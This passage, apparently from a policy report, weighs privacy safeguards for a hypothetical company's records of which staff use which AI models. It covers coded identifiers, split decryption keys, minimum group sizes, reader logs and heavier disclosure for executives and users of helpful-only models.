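Keeping the content log closed protects staff only if the usage record contains no free text. A written purpose such as "draft complaint about test plan 88" would reveal almost as much as the content log, so employees should choose from a short list of purposes.

Tarnfield could also round session times to the day. Representatives might see that a session took place on 12 May and used 22 GPU-hours, but not that it ran from 14:03 to 16:48. This would hide when staff took lunch or worked late, but it would also hide that an executive used a model only at three in the morning. The exact times should therefore stay in a sealed version that an investigator could open.

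Replacing names with codes protects people less than it seems to. If each yes-or-no fact halves the number of candidates, it takes about 12 facts to identify one of Tarnfield's 3,000 employees, because 2^12 is 4,096, and about four to identify one of Heron-4-H's 12 users. A representative who knew which colleagues had been at work on four particular days might be able to match a code to one of them.

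The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that coded data might not count as personal data for a reader who has no realistic way of identifying the people in it. A colleague who works nearby can often identify them, and the data remains personal for the company that holds the key to the code.

Changing the codes every month would stop a reader from building a long profile of one person. But it would also break up patterns that span several months, which Forethought wants reviewers to look for. A reasonable compromise would be to change the codes monthly for ordinary models and keep them constant for helpful-only models.

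Somebody also has to be able to turn a code back into a name. Tarnfield could split the key among the head of security, the staff representatives and the outside auditor, so that any two of them, but no one alone, could look up a name. They would need a specific reason, such as a session with no matching test plan, and would tell the employee afterwards unless that would spoil an investigation. This would stop the head of security from looking people up on his own, and it would let the representatives and the auditor look someone up when he refused.

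Delaying the records would make them less useful to a spy or a nosy colleague. With a 90-day delay, nobody reading the records in May could tell who was off sick that month. But the tester's session on 12 May would not appear until 10 August, and the owner of Heron-4-H is due to delete the model on 30 June. A reader who found something strange in August could no longer ask anyone to test the model. A better policy would delay the totals that all staff see and give representatives the individual records at once.

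Even then, about 30 people would read records about their colleagues, and some would be curious about friends and rivals. A company could bar managers from the role and stop representatives from reading their own teams' records. The second rule has a drawback, because a person's teammates are often the only ones who know that a project doesn't need so much compute. Tarnfield could let a representative from another department read the record and ask the team a general question, such as how much compute a typical test requires.

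### Reading without leaving a trace

A log of who has read the registry can expose an employee who is preparing a complaint. Suppose a newspaper reveals that Heron-4-H exists. All 3,000 employees could have read the model's entry, but the log shows that 90 opened it that month and seven did so in the week before the article. Two of the seven had previously criticised the model. Both are now suspected of being the source, though one of them may only have been curious.

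Companies have strong reasons to search for leakers. Meta said in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information. Reporting a suspected violation to a regulator is very different from tipping off a journalist, and the law often protects such reports, but the same usage log would help a company find an employee who did either.

Tarnfield could avoid keeping a log of who reads the registry by copying the whole file to every company laptop each night. Staff could then open any entry without sending a request to a server. The file would have 40 full entries and a few hundred lines for fine-tuned variants, and would take up well under a megabyte.

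A company might still give each employee a slightly different copy, so that it could trace a leaked copy to its owner. Tarnfield could rule this out by publishing a single hash for the file, so that employees could check their own copies against it. Neither measure would help if the laptop ran software like Meta's, which takes screenshots of whatever the employee is reading.

Usage records are too sensitive to go without a log of who reads them. Without one, a company couldn't catch people snooping, as the hospital in the email trial was able to. The outside auditor, rather than Tarnfield, could keep this log and tell the company only about serious abuse, such as a representative downloading thousands of records. A legitimate complaint would give the auditor no reason to reveal who had read what beforehand.

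Employees can also ask a representative to look at the records for them, so that any challenge appears in the log under the representative's name. But the employee then loses the dated record that could help her prove retaliation. She could replace it by leaving a sealed, dated note with the auditor, to be opened only if her employer later punished her.

### Groups too small to publish

Organisations that publish statistics about people often withhold figures for small groups. A company might publish usage totals only for groups of at least ten, so that readers can't tell what any one person did. But this rule would also hide the usage of a three-person executive team.

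Suppose three Tarnfield executives use 300 GPU-hours in May running an unreleased model for "strategy". Under the rule, Tarnfield would leave their line out of the totals. It could instead add them to the 60 people in its planning department, who used 1,200 GPU-hours. Staff would then see that 63 people had used 1,500 GPU-hours. The average of about 24 each would look unremarkable, even though the executives averaged 100.

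A minimum group size would therefore hide the users it is most important to expose, such as leaders with exclusive access to the best models. Forethought warns that leaders might demand such access on grounds of security or productivity. A minimum of three would reveal the executive team's total usage but still hide a chief executive who used a model alone, while a minimum of one would protect nobody's privacy.

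The rule can also fail to protect the people it is meant for. Heron-4-H has 12 permitted users, of whom ten are testers, so both groups are large enough for their totals to be published. If the totals are 900 GPU-hours for all 12 and 860 for the testers, the other two users, the test engineer and the chief scientist, used 40 between them. The test engineer knows she used five, so she can work out that the chief scientist used 35. Tarnfield could prevent this by withholding the testers' total too, but staff would then know even less.

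A partial solution is to keep the line but remove the exact figures. Staff would see that "fewer than ten people" had used an unreleased model for strategy, and that this took more than 100 GPU-hours. They could then ask a representative to look at the individual records. But a line about three junior researchers would be just as easy to trace to them, and colleagues have much less reason to check on them than on executives.

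### More disclosure for more powerful users

One way out is to make disclosure depend on the user's authority and the danger of the model. Tarnfield already does some of this by showing representatives the names of its 20 most senior managers. A fuller version might look like this:

| User | Released model | Unreleased model | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most staff | Totals for groups of ten or more | Coded records; representatives read a sample | Coded records; representatives read all of them |
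| 20 senior managers | Totals for groups of ten or more | Named records for representatives | Named records for representatives; monthly totals by name for all staff |

The last two columns of the managers' row would have no minimum group size. The representatives would see the names of the three executives who used an unreleased model for strategy, but only codes for three junior researchers who did the same.

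It is fair to ask more of senior managers because they can do more damage with a powerful model and fewer people can question them. They can also punish a critic much more easily than a junior engineer can. Forethought similarly recommends model security that would hold up even against senior executives.

Executives have legitimate secrets, though. If the chief executive and the head of finance suddenly used 200 GPU-hours on "acquisitions", staff could guess that the company was about to buy a competitor, and some might trade shares on that guess. To prevent this, the monthly totals for all staff could leave out the purpose or appear three months late. The text of executives' sessions should stay as private as anyone else's, since it may also include personal medical questions, such as one about a blood test.

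Job titles are an imperfect guide to power. A storage administrator who can copy the weights of Heron-4-H may be more dangerous than a vice-president of marketing. Tarnfield would do better to list anyone who can approve access, change the logs or copy the weights of a restricted model. This would also make it harder for executives to stay off the list by giving themselves lower-ranking titles.

Delegation is another easy way to get around the scheme. A chief executive could ask an assistant to run the sessions, and the record would show only the assistant's code. Tarnfield's rule that a person must answer for every AI agent doesn't cover this, so each record would need another field for the person who requested the work. A loyal assistant could leave that field blank, but would be personally responsible for the session.

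The scheme would reduce privacy most for the few researchers who need dangerous models. Representatives read every Heron-4-H session, about 50 a month for each user. The average Tarnfield employee has about 330 sessions a month, of which a 1% sample would include only about three. These researchers would have about 15 times as many sessions read as the average employee, although they have little authority and their work is meant to make the models safer.

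They would also face more false suspicion. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, groups of readers wrongly flagged 10% of clean records. If Tarnfield's representatives wrongly flagged these sessions at the same rate, the 12 users would have to answer 60 unfounded challenges a month, or five each. At half an hour per answer, that would take 30 hours a month in total. Some testers might stick to routine tests that nobody would question, and others might move to a team where nobody read their records. Either would make it harder for the company to find out what its models can do.

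Representatives could reduce the burden by reviewing each test plan once and then challenging only the sessions that went outside it. Tarnfield could also give the testers a small allowance for experiments they don't have to explain, perhaps 20 of the model's 400 GPU-hours a week. The allowance shouldn't extend to the chief scientist, because 20 GPU-hours would be more than enough for the kind of private conversations that the records are meant to reveal.
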